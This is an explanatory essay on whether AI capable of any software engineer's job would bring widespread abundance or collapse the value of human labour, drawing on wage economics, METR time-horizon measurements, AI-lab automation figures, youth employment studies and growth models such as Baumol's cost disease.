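# Would AI That Can Do Any Software Engineer's Job Meet Most Human Needs or Make Human Labour Worthless?

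## The question and the economics it needs

Software engineering is designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. People do almost all of it at a computer, employers pay well for it, and AI systems have taken over a growing part of it since the early 2020s. A system that could do any software engineer's job could probably also do much of an economy's accounting, legal research, design and administration, because that work also consists of reading, reasoning and producing files. Economists and technologists disagree about how this would affect prices, wages and the people who live on wages.

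The hopeful answer starts from the fact that workers receive about 60 percent of national income in the United States, so most of what a buyer pays for anything ends up as somebody's pay somewhere along the supply chain. If AI labour (work done by AI systems that would otherwise need a paid person) takes over at a small fraction of the cost, nearly everything becomes cheap. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further in a post quoted in Futurism's *Dismay Check*, claiming that a crash in wages would necessarily bring prices down to near zero.

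The bleak answer rests on the fact that most adults own little that brings in money apart from their time. If a machine can do the same work, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, works out the limiting case in which compute (computing capacity, including chips and electricity) can do all economically valuable work. Wages then settle at the cost of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work, and workers' share of GDP tends to zero. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, estimates roughly a one-in-three chance that within twenty years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two-in-three chance that they will within a hundred.

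Both of them assume full automation, in which AI and robots can do every economically useful task, including physical work. The question assumes less. An AI that can do any software engineer's job would bring at most full cognitive automation, in which AI can do every task that a person can do at a computer, but people are still needed for physical work such as fixing roofs.

### Why the "or" misleads

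Barnett distinguishes wages from living standards, though wages have long been a good guide to them. In the same essay, he adds that people on starvation wages might still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Nine months later, in *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that full automation would collapse wages and also make most people vastly better off. They write for Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about that automation as soon as possible, so they have an interest in reassuring people. For most people to be better off, they would need income from something other than wages. Korinek (2022) names two possible sources, widely held capital and public benefits, and expects mass misery without something of the kind if wages fall far.

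Abundance here means that nearly everyone can obtain the goods and services that meet most human needs, which high total output alone does not guarantee. Whether human labour keeps its value is a separate question. "Worthless" need not mean a wage of zero, since, as Barnett points out, a person can always find work by accepting low enough pay. A more useful test is whether a typical adult could live on the wage. Answering yes or no to each question gives four imaginable societies.

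| | Labour valuable: a typical adult can live on wages | Labour worthless: wages are too low to live on |
|---|---|---|
| **Most needs met** | AI keeps the accounts and drafts the contracts for pennies. People nurse, wire houses, coach and cook for one another, and an hour of that work buys more than it used to. | Hardly anyone works for a living. Dividends and state payments cover food, housing and care, and people work if they enjoy it. |
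| **Many needs unmet** | Software and advice cost next to nothing, but homes, nurses and builders are scarce. People who do the scarce work earn well. Many others wait months for care and lose their savings on cheap goods to higher rent. | The owners of compute and land trade mostly with one another. Everyone else has almost nothing to sell, and even cheap goods are out of reach without an income. |

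Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to illustrate how people could live comfortably when nobody needs their labour. Migrants make up roughly 94 percent of its workforce, while citizens have a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. In the analogy, robots stand in for the migrants and humanity for the citizens. It holds except that Qatari citizens already have a legal claim on the money. Barnett and colleagues concede that people with negligible capital might starve, but they consider the risk small for citizens of high-income democracies, a group that excludes most of the world's population.

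A society with both abundance and good wages depends on people continuing to pay for human labour. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects that they will, because richer buyers increasingly want relationships, status and exclusivity, which bring people back into production. High wages can also coexist with unmet needs, as when a shortage of nurses raises their pay and leaves more patients waiting. Of the four societies, this one is probably the closest to the present.

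### Wages, prices and shares

A worker's marginal product is the extra output that comes from adding that worker while everything else stays the same. Suppose four bakers make 100 loaves an hour and a fifth raises the total to 108. If each loaf brings in $3 after ingredients, the fifth baker adds $24 an hour, and in a competitive market rival bakeries bid the wage up to about that figure. The fifth baker adds only 8 loaves, where the first four averaged 25, because the oven is no bigger. Barnett applies the same reasoning to AI that can replace any worker. He argues that it amounts to a huge increase in the supply of labour, which pushes the marginal product down unless the amount of equipment grows and methods improve as well. Barnett thinks better methods could plausibly keep wages up for many years before they fall.

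Whether AI raises or lowers a particular worker's pay depends largely on whether it takes the worker's place (a substitute) or makes the worker's time more useful (a complement). Suppose each visit to a clinic needs half an hour of examination and half an hour of record-keeping. A nurse who does both sees eight patients in an eight-hour day. With AI keeping the records, the nurse can see sixteen, and if enough patients will come at the going price, an hour of the nurse's time is worth up to twice as much. The same software is a substitute for a clerk whose whole job was keeping the records. Even for the nurse, faster record-keeping would not raise the number above sixteen, because each examination still takes half an hour.

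*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, models the whole economy on this pattern. Within a task, AI and workers are perfect substitutes. Different tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If one task's price halves relative to another's, buyers use only about 41 percent more of it relative to the other (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41), so their relative spending on it falls by about 29 percent. Spending therefore shifts toward tasks that have not become cheaper. The 0.5 is an assumption. Published estimates range from below one to above one, and above one, spending shifts toward the tasks that have become cheaper.

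The real wage is what an hour's pay can buy. If pay falls from $30 to $15 an hour while the price of a week's groceries falls from $120 to $40, the work needed to buy them falls from four hours to two hours and forty minutes. The real wage, measured in groceries, rises by half even though the money wage halves. A forecast that wages will crash therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to money wages or real wages. Barnett means real wages, since a wage below subsistence cannot buy enough food at whatever food then costs.

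The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and it can fall while workers' total income stays the same. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. If output without AI is 100, workers get 60. With AI, output is 132.4 and the labour share is 45.2 percent, so workers get 59.8. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, cites this to support the view that a falling share need not mean falling pay. The arithmetic is right, but a large amount of income shifts from workers in cognitive occupations to other workers. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and employment there is 21.5 percent below its mid-2026 level. Wages in all other occupations are 33.6 percent higher, though the model leaves out advances in robotics.

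Total output is an even weaker guide to what a given household can buy. Imagine ten households that can each buy 100 baskets of goods a year, or 1,000 baskets in all. AI doubles output to 2,000 baskets. One household owns the computers and takes 1,550 baskets, and the other nine get 50 each. Average income has doubled, but nine of the ten households can buy only half as much as before. Lower prices don't help them further, because measuring income in baskets already accounts for prices.

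### The chain from software to needs

The hopeful answer is a chain of four steps, each of which can fail on its own.

| Step | What could break it |
|---|---|
| AI does any software engineer's job, so it does all cognitive work | A computer can run and test code at once, while a legal strategy or a business plan may take years to prove wrong. Other jobs also rest on unwritten knowledge, personal trust or a licence. |
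| AI does all cognitive work, so output soars | Physical work, slow adoption, or shortages of chips and power hold everything else back. |
| Output soars, so prices fall | Land and energy stay scarce, dominant firms keep their prices up, or the extra output consists of data centres instead of things that households buy. |
| Prices fall, so needs are met | Incomes fall faster than prices, or the things people most need are the ones that did not get cheaper. |

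Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, granted the steps before it, should give the whole chain about 41 percent (0.8⁴).

The evidence is mixed on whether AI that can do software engineering could also do all other cognitive work. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports two test results that seem to conflict. On GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional seven hours on average, expert judges rated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as equal to or better than human ones 83 percent of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system in March 2026 completed 4.17 percent to a human standard. Tawil takes the low score as a sign that AI's success at coding may be an aberration. The difference in task length could also explain much of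 the gap between the scores, and stronger models have come out since.

Furman (2026) gives an example from outside software in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that the council would still need about ten people with AI to do most of what its staff of thirty-five did then. Furman treats deciding what the council should do next as a different and more important question than reproducing its past work.

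Informed people disagree widely about whether output would soar. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists considered a world in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and acts at the level of highly competent chief executives, while robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks. The median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in that world, compared with 2.5 percent in their ordinary forecasts. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario produces 15.4 percent growth in 2030 without any leap in robotics. Different assumptions about the speed of adoption probably explain much of the gap. Economists in the survey cited decades-long lags with earlier technologies and power plants that take years to build, while the extreme scenario assumes that by 2030 firms use AI on 60 percent of the work it can affect. The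 economists gave the world they considered only a 14 percent chance, but they answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of 2026's advances. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050 in such a world. That forecast bears more on the last step of the chain than on growth.

### Who stands where

Tawil sorts the participants into three camps. The alarmed, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour within roughly a decade. Tawil quotes Korinek alongside Amodei. The patient, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu, expect the change to take several decades, because AI is unreliable and organisations are slow to rebuild themselves around it. The excited expect AI to create more work for people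 than it removes. Andreessen is sure of this, while the economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson think it possible if institutions steer AI toward helping workers.

The camps disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread, and about how much new human work it will create. The patient camp doubts the early steps of the chain. The alarmed camp and the most confident members of the excited camp largely accept those steps but disagree with each other about the value of labour, which enters the chain only at the end, through household income.

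The map sorts people by what they expect for jobs, so some positions fit it badly. Barnett and colleagues forecast a collapse in wages and welcome it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policies that favour employers in bargaining, with technology playing little part. On that view, the fifth baker may add $24 an hour but be paid $17. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can clear, and that we should fear mediocre AI. The model of Korinek and colleagues would justify that worry. In it, automating a task moves the task's whole wage bill to the owners of capital however small the saving, so a small saving leaves little gain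 to offset the loss.

When *The Wall Street Journal* polled 16 leading economists in June 2026, eight expected AI to make no net difference to the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a blog post about an open letter of the same name. The letter, published that July, warned that AI could bring both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards, as quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it. Korinek and Brynjolfsson were among the organisers and Acemoglu joined them, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), so the group included one economist from each of Tawil's camps.

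## What doing any software engineer's job would require

Software engineers spend only part of their time writing code. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a 2019 summary of earlier studies in which that share ranged from 9 to 61 percent.

Suppose a chain of clinics wants a program for booking appointments. The engineer has to find out that receptionists hold back two slots each morning for urgent cases, which nobody has written down. They have to choose a design that will still work if the chain buys twenty more clinics, and agree with the billing company on how the two systems will exchange records. Then they write the code and test it. They keep the program running for years as the rules on patient data change, and if it double-books a surgeon, they have to explain why and fix it.

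"AI that can do any software engineer's job" could therefore mean two different things. In the weak sense, AI writes all the code and people do everything else. Some companies were close to that by late 2026. In the strong sense, an employer could fill any software engineering post with an AI system, give it the access and vague instructions a new hire would get, and receive work at least as good for as long as the post exists. The system would do this without help from anyone with engineering expertise. The strong sense is the capability threshold that matters here, because only then could an employer do without engineers. The threshold doesn't include price, so a system could meet it and still cost more than a person.

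### Early to start, late to finish

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) set the same standard in *How to fully automate software engineering*. They note that compilers, which translate readable code into machine instructions, already produce nearly all the machine code in use. Ready-made code libraries have since let web developers add features in a few lines that they would have written by hand in 2000. The number of engineers still grew, because they moved on to work the tools couldn't do. Erdil and colleagues expect the same at first with AI, with engineers spending less time on code and more on deciding what an application should cover, planning its features, testing it and coordinating teams.

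That retreat ends only when AI can do those things too. By then, they argue, it would be able to take on nearly every responsibility a person can carry out at a computer. They conclude that software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs AI partly automates and among the last it fully automates, probably after it has taken over a large share of other office work.

Mechanize's reasoning is partly about how AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores each one. A computer can easily check whether new code passes existing tests. It is much harder to score automatically whether the system understood a customer who had no full specification in mind, whether the code will be easy to change later, or whether an early decision ruled out better options. This grading problem is real, although Mechanize builds training environments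 and so has a commercial interest in the view that better ones are what AI needs most.

The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks, because compilers only translate code, while AI systems already do some planning and testing too. The history of compilers is good reason to expect that engineers will outlast the automation of coding, but it is little evidence of how long they will keep the rest of the job.

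### From one job to every job at a computer

If AI did pass the threshold in the strong sense, it would need little more to do other cognitive work, partly because the strong definition already includes most of the abilities required. A system that can interview clients, weigh competing priorities and deal with its own mistakes over several years has most of what a project manager or a management consultant needs. There is plenty of evidence for the weak sense, such as AI writing nearly all the code at some firms, but AI that passes only in that sense would need many more abilities to do other cognitive work. Evidence for the weak sense therefore doesn't support the conclusion that AI can do nearly all office work, which only the strong sense supports.

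Even in the strong sense, doing any software engineer's job doesn't require every skill that other jobs do. An engineer can build excellent hospital software without being able to diagnose a patient. These gaps might close quickly, because AI models already have a great deal of book knowledge about medicine and law. They have mostly lacked the ability to carry a long piece of work through to the end, and a system that had learned to do this in software might well do it elsewhere. But Erdil and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning tends to produce models that are good at the narrow tasks they trained on and don't generalise well beyond them. They think richer training will fix this. If it doesn't, each occupation will need its own training tasks and graders.

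Some people argue that AI doesn't need to learn other jobs because it can write the software that automates them, and this is partly right. Many firms still pay people to handle billing, scheduling and compliance because a custom program would have cost more than it saved. Nearly free engineering would make many of those programs worthwhile. But cheap code helps most where code was the expensive part, and software is only a small share of total output. An insurer that wants to automate its claims desk must still find out how experienced staff handle unusual cases, and a program can't inspect a flooded basement unless a person or machine takes a camera there.

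In a more ambitious version, AI engineers improve AI itself, and the improved models then do the other jobs directly. Software engineering would then lead to the automation of other jobs even if ordinary programs automated very little. This requires AI that is good at research as well as coding, which is one reason to look closely at what AI companies report about their own staff.

### Where capability stood in late 2026

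The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has an AI system try each task several times and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50 percent chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the AI can manage rather than how long the AI works, since AI systems usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

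In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days for a skilled person, for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the people tested.

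The pace of doubling seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could really be anything from 12 to 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tenfold increases aren't equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

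Even if the 27-hour figure were exact, it would not mean that AI could take over any 27 hours of an engineer's work. The people METR tested were new to each task, like a contractor on the first day, and someone who had maintained the same system for years would be faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the scoring is holistic. Trying again does not always help either. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about that length and always failed on another third.

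METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

On very well-specified work, though, the horizon may understate what AI can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March 2026, mentions AI agents that had written an imperfect web browser and C compiler, either of which would take a person weeks or months. The agents did an impressive amount of engineering, but both kinds of program have detailed published standards, so other people had already decided what the programs should do.

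Figures from real workplaces are lower. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of the research tasks that staff delegated to them and that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may partly have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

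The gap widens if an employer wants reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which works out at about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the larger number comes from converting other test scores into METR's units, and critics have objected that some of the workplace tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even if the workplace estimate is several times too low, an engineer who needed help that often wouldn't keep most jobs for long.

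An engineering job also includes projects far longer than anything METR tests. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* compares two that its author helped to lead. Three people built the first version of what became Google Docs in four months, or one person-year, and fixed problems as they came up. The second project, a system for analysing computer logs, took about 100 person-years. It required skills that the first didn't, such as spotting the single change that would remove a whole category of faults, or rebuilding the product over several years after the largest customer left. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that software engineering won't be fully automated until AI can lead projects of that size. Extending METR's trend from 2025, when models managed two-hour tasks and the doubling time was seven months, gave a date around 2035. Starting instead from 27 hours,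 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives late 2030, after about thirteen doublings. The 2030 date is for a 50 percent success rate on tidy tasks, and it assumes that the trend holds across a several-thousandfold increase in length.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic has handed more of its own engineering to AI than most companies have. In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae that month in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, the company said its Claude models made more than 90 percent of its code contributions. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

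The amount of code is a poor guide to the amount of useful work. Suppose coding takes 61 percent of an engineer's time, the top of the range in the studies that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, and every piece of code needs its usual share of planning and checking. Even if coding became instantaneous, output would then rise at most 2.6-fold (1 ÷ 0.39). Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that more code need not bring a proportional gain in research, though this is his personal opinion and some colleagues dispute it. On these assumptions, a 45-fold increase in code can't come only from doing the old work faster. Much of it must be code that nobody would have bothered to write before, unless AI has also taken over a good part of the planning and checking. People still do some of the checking, and The Decoder reported that human code review had become the bottleneck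 at Anthropic.

A second measure covers research and development as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of that work AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervised. It led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, and did none of the work with full autonomy.

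The 26 percent is a share of tasks, weighted by the time they take people, and the product under study did the rating. It doesn't show how good the results were or how many engineers Anthropic could do without. In an outside assessment of the effect on progress, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the difference, but it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Roughly doubling the pace is a large effect, but it is far less than 45-fold, and people were still setting the direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, described a similar situation, in which agents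 could carry out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### The case that jobs survive the threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor think the search for a threshold is a mistake. They describe software work as a sandwich. The top layer is deciding what to build, the middle is building it, and the bottom is delivering something that the team has checked and will answer for. AI compresses the middle layer. The other two need people who understand the code, the business and its customers, and Narayanan and Kapoor claim that better AI alone won't remove that need.

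Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code written but only 30 percent more software releases. People did not use the resulting mobile apps any more than before.

Narayanan and Kapoor also examined layoffs that companies had blamed on AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs and credited AI, but its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic and it was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an investor campaigned for lower costs. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent had done so because of AI they were using. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation played a part. By late May 2026, one company had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000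 workers.

The two authors acknowledge that companies may have reasons not to tick that box. They also argue that firms that adopt AI mostly slow their hiring instead of dismissing people. That is probably right, but it weakens the layoff evidence, because we would then expect few AI layoffs whether the effect on jobs was large or small.

Their argument about future employment depends on demand for software. If AI lets each engineer produce five times as much, employment holds steady as long as customers want five times as much software. They think customers may want even more, because the amount of software in the world has grown about a millionfold while the number of programmers in the United States rose from almost none to millions.

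This is a persuasive account of the years up to 2026, but throughout those years AI could do only part of the job. A system that met the strong definition would decide, execute and deliver, so even a fivefold increase in demand for programs would create no work for engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can have it made cheaply, so the advantage shifts to harder decisions that people still make. But this works only while there are harder decisions that people make better than AI.

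There are signs that the outer layers are getting thinner. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a comment on the essay, the developer Simon Willison (2026) finds that AI also helps with deciding and verifying, although he thinks an engineer's value still lies in understanding the problem deeply. Anthropic has tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions, where the researcher has to choose what to do next. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is one company's internal experiment on research decisions, and clinics with unwritten booking rules may be harder, but it suggests that AI's judgement is improving along with its other abilities.

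Accountability is a more durable reason to keep human engineers, because it doesn't depend on what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that societies can choose, through law and professional norms, to keep a person responsible for important software. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. But a building site needs far fewer crane operators than it once needed labourers. A law can require a responsible human for every system without limiting how many systems one person may be responsible for. At present, one person can supervise only so much. Willison reports that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. If agents became reliable enough to need only an occasional check, the profession could survive under such a law with a small fraction of its members.

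### The employment record

Software engineers had not lost their jobs in large numbers by 2026. Their number in the United States was still growing, but Federal Reserve economists cited by Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 8 or 9 percent fewer engineers than there would otherwise have been. The estimate doesn't cover the self-employed, so some of the shortfall may be engineers who started businesses.

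The clearest warning concerns young workers. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, including software development, had fallen 13 percent relative to the least exposed. They allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, so companies shrinking across the board wouldn't by themselves explain the result. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) put the gap between young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers at 19 percent.

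The 19 percent gap is relative to peers, so it isn't necessarily the size of the job loss. If employment among the peers had risen by 10 percent, the exposed group would have shrunk by about 11 percent (1.10 × 0.81 ≈ 0.89). The pattern does fit the sandwich, because junior engineers mostly do the execution, which AI now does cheaply, while senior engineers decide and review. But if nobody hires juniors, it's unclear where the next senior engineers will come from.

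Evidence from other countries is less clear. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no fall in total headcount. This could be an early stage of the American pattern, because a drop in hiring takes time to reduce the number of people employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a generally weak market for young workers.

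All of these comparisons have trouble isolating the effect of AI, because technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates from 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of that problem, but a firm that has hired too many programmers may still cut back on junior programmers in particular. The American results probably include an effect of AI, but its size is uncertain.

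More data of this kind would still be of little use for predicting the effects of full replacement, because every worker in it had a job that AI could only partly do. While AI can do only part of an engineer's job, cheaper code can make the engineer's judgement more valuable and raise demand for engineers. Once AI supplies the judgement as well, the same fall in cost works against them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, that of elevator operator, where machines took over the whole job.

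## From cheap software to cheap goods

Suppose AI passes the threshold in the strong sense, and software costs nothing to write or maintain. In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates that even an infinite amount of software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, because software makes up about 2 percent of the economy. The same calculation gives a larger but still finite gain for full cognitive automation.

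### How much more an economy could produce

A builder spends ten days on each kitchen, three on drawings, quotes, orders and invoices, and seven on fitting it. If AI does all the desk work instantly and at no cost, each kitchen takes seven days, so the builder can finish ten in the 70 days that seven used to take, a 43 percent rise in output (10 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.43). More generally, if a share x of the work no longer takes any time, the rest takes 1 − x of the old time, so output can rise to at most 1/(1 − x) times its old level.

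In November 2025, the computer scientist Boaz Barak applied this limit to the whole economy in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, on the blog Windows on Theory. For software, x is about 0.02 and the limit is 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. For cognitive work, Barak sets x at half of what workers earn, or about 30 percent of GDP. The limit is then 1/0.7, a gain of about 43 percent. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 3.5 percent growth a year, compared with a long-run American average of about 2 percent per person.

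Real AI will be fast rather than infinitely fast. For that case, Barak uses a simplified version of a model by Benjamin Jones, the Northwestern economist who warned of mediocre AI. Let ρ be the share of the work that AI can't do, and let λ be the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Productivity then rises by a factor of

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

This is the weighted harmonic mean of 1, the speed of the unchanged work, and λ. With ρ at 0.7, AI that is ten times faster raises output by 37 percent, AI that is a hundred times faster raises it by 42 percent, and infinitely fast AI raises it by 43 percent. An ordinary weighted average would give an increase to about 31 times the original output for AI that is a hundred times faster (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7). The harmonic mean is lower because it averages the time each part takes. Fitting the kitchen still takes seven days, and once the desk work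 is down to an afternoon, there is little time left to save.

The kitchen example also assumes that the person who no longer does desk work spends the time fitting kitchens, and does it just as well. Across a whole economy, this means accountants becoming roofers. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume instead that nobody changes tasks. Output then rises only as far as extra cognitive work can make up for scarce physical work, as when better planning saves a roofer a second trip. They find that making a share s of the economy free multiplies output by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula matches Barak's limit.

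In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones assumes that a research team can move its money to whatever is slowing its work. The exponent then becomes 1/(1 − σ), which is always larger. Applied to a whole economy, this formula describes what would happen if everyone whose work AI took over became equally productive at the remaining work.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Free software (2% of the economy), nobody changes tasks | Free cognitive work (a third), nobody changes tasks | Free cognitive work (a third), everyone moves to other work |
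|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% | +72% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +125% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | +406% |

Software on its own has little effect anywhere in this range. The effect of free cognitive work depends heavily on σ and on how well people can change occupations. At σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, it adds only about 19 percent if nobody changes occupation (their draft rounds it to 18). If σ is 1 or more, the gain has no limit, because enough cognitive work could make up for any shortage of physical work.

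Some people do think σ is that high. *comment on barnett 2025*, a forum post, describes an estimate by Barnett in which about 34 percent of tasks could be done remotely and the remote workforce grows a thousandfold. Output rises 300-fold if the elasticity is 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold if it is 0.5. Barnett based his estimates of σ on the pandemic, when people abruptly moved in-person work online. But a lawyer who meets a client by video is doing the same task in a different way, so the pandemic is weak evidence about whether an economy with too few plumbers could make do with more lawyers.

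The history of computing is better evidence, and it points to a σ below 1. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of spending should have grown as its price collapsed. Charles Jones shows that information technology has instead stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of American value added since the mid-1980s. Benjamin Jones reports estimates of σ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the typical estimate is about 0.5. Those estimates come from differences between the people on research teams rather than between machines, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

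### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold everything else back. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals had gone brittle in the cold. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. In the paper that shares the talk's title, Jones also points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors in a desktop computer as they had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Researchers still have to decide what to test, even though a computer can run a statistical test in an instant.

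William Baumol described in 1967 how uneven productivity growth affects prices. Suppose a barber and a factory worker both earn $20 an hour, and new machines double what the factory worker produces. The factory can now pay $40. The barbershop has to pay something close to that or its barbers will leave, so a haircut costs nearly twice as much even though it takes just as long. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It helps explain why farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy even as they became so productive. AI might cause a milder version if it displaces office workers instead of creating better-paid jobs that attract barbers, since some of those office workers could learn to cut hair, but haircuts would still become expensive relative to software.

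Software's recent contribution to productivity growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that it matters so little. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find that software and software research contributed half of the growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. Productivity grew by 2 percent a year, so software added about 1 percentage point a year. Over seven years, that is about 7 percent, more than three times the gain expected from free software.

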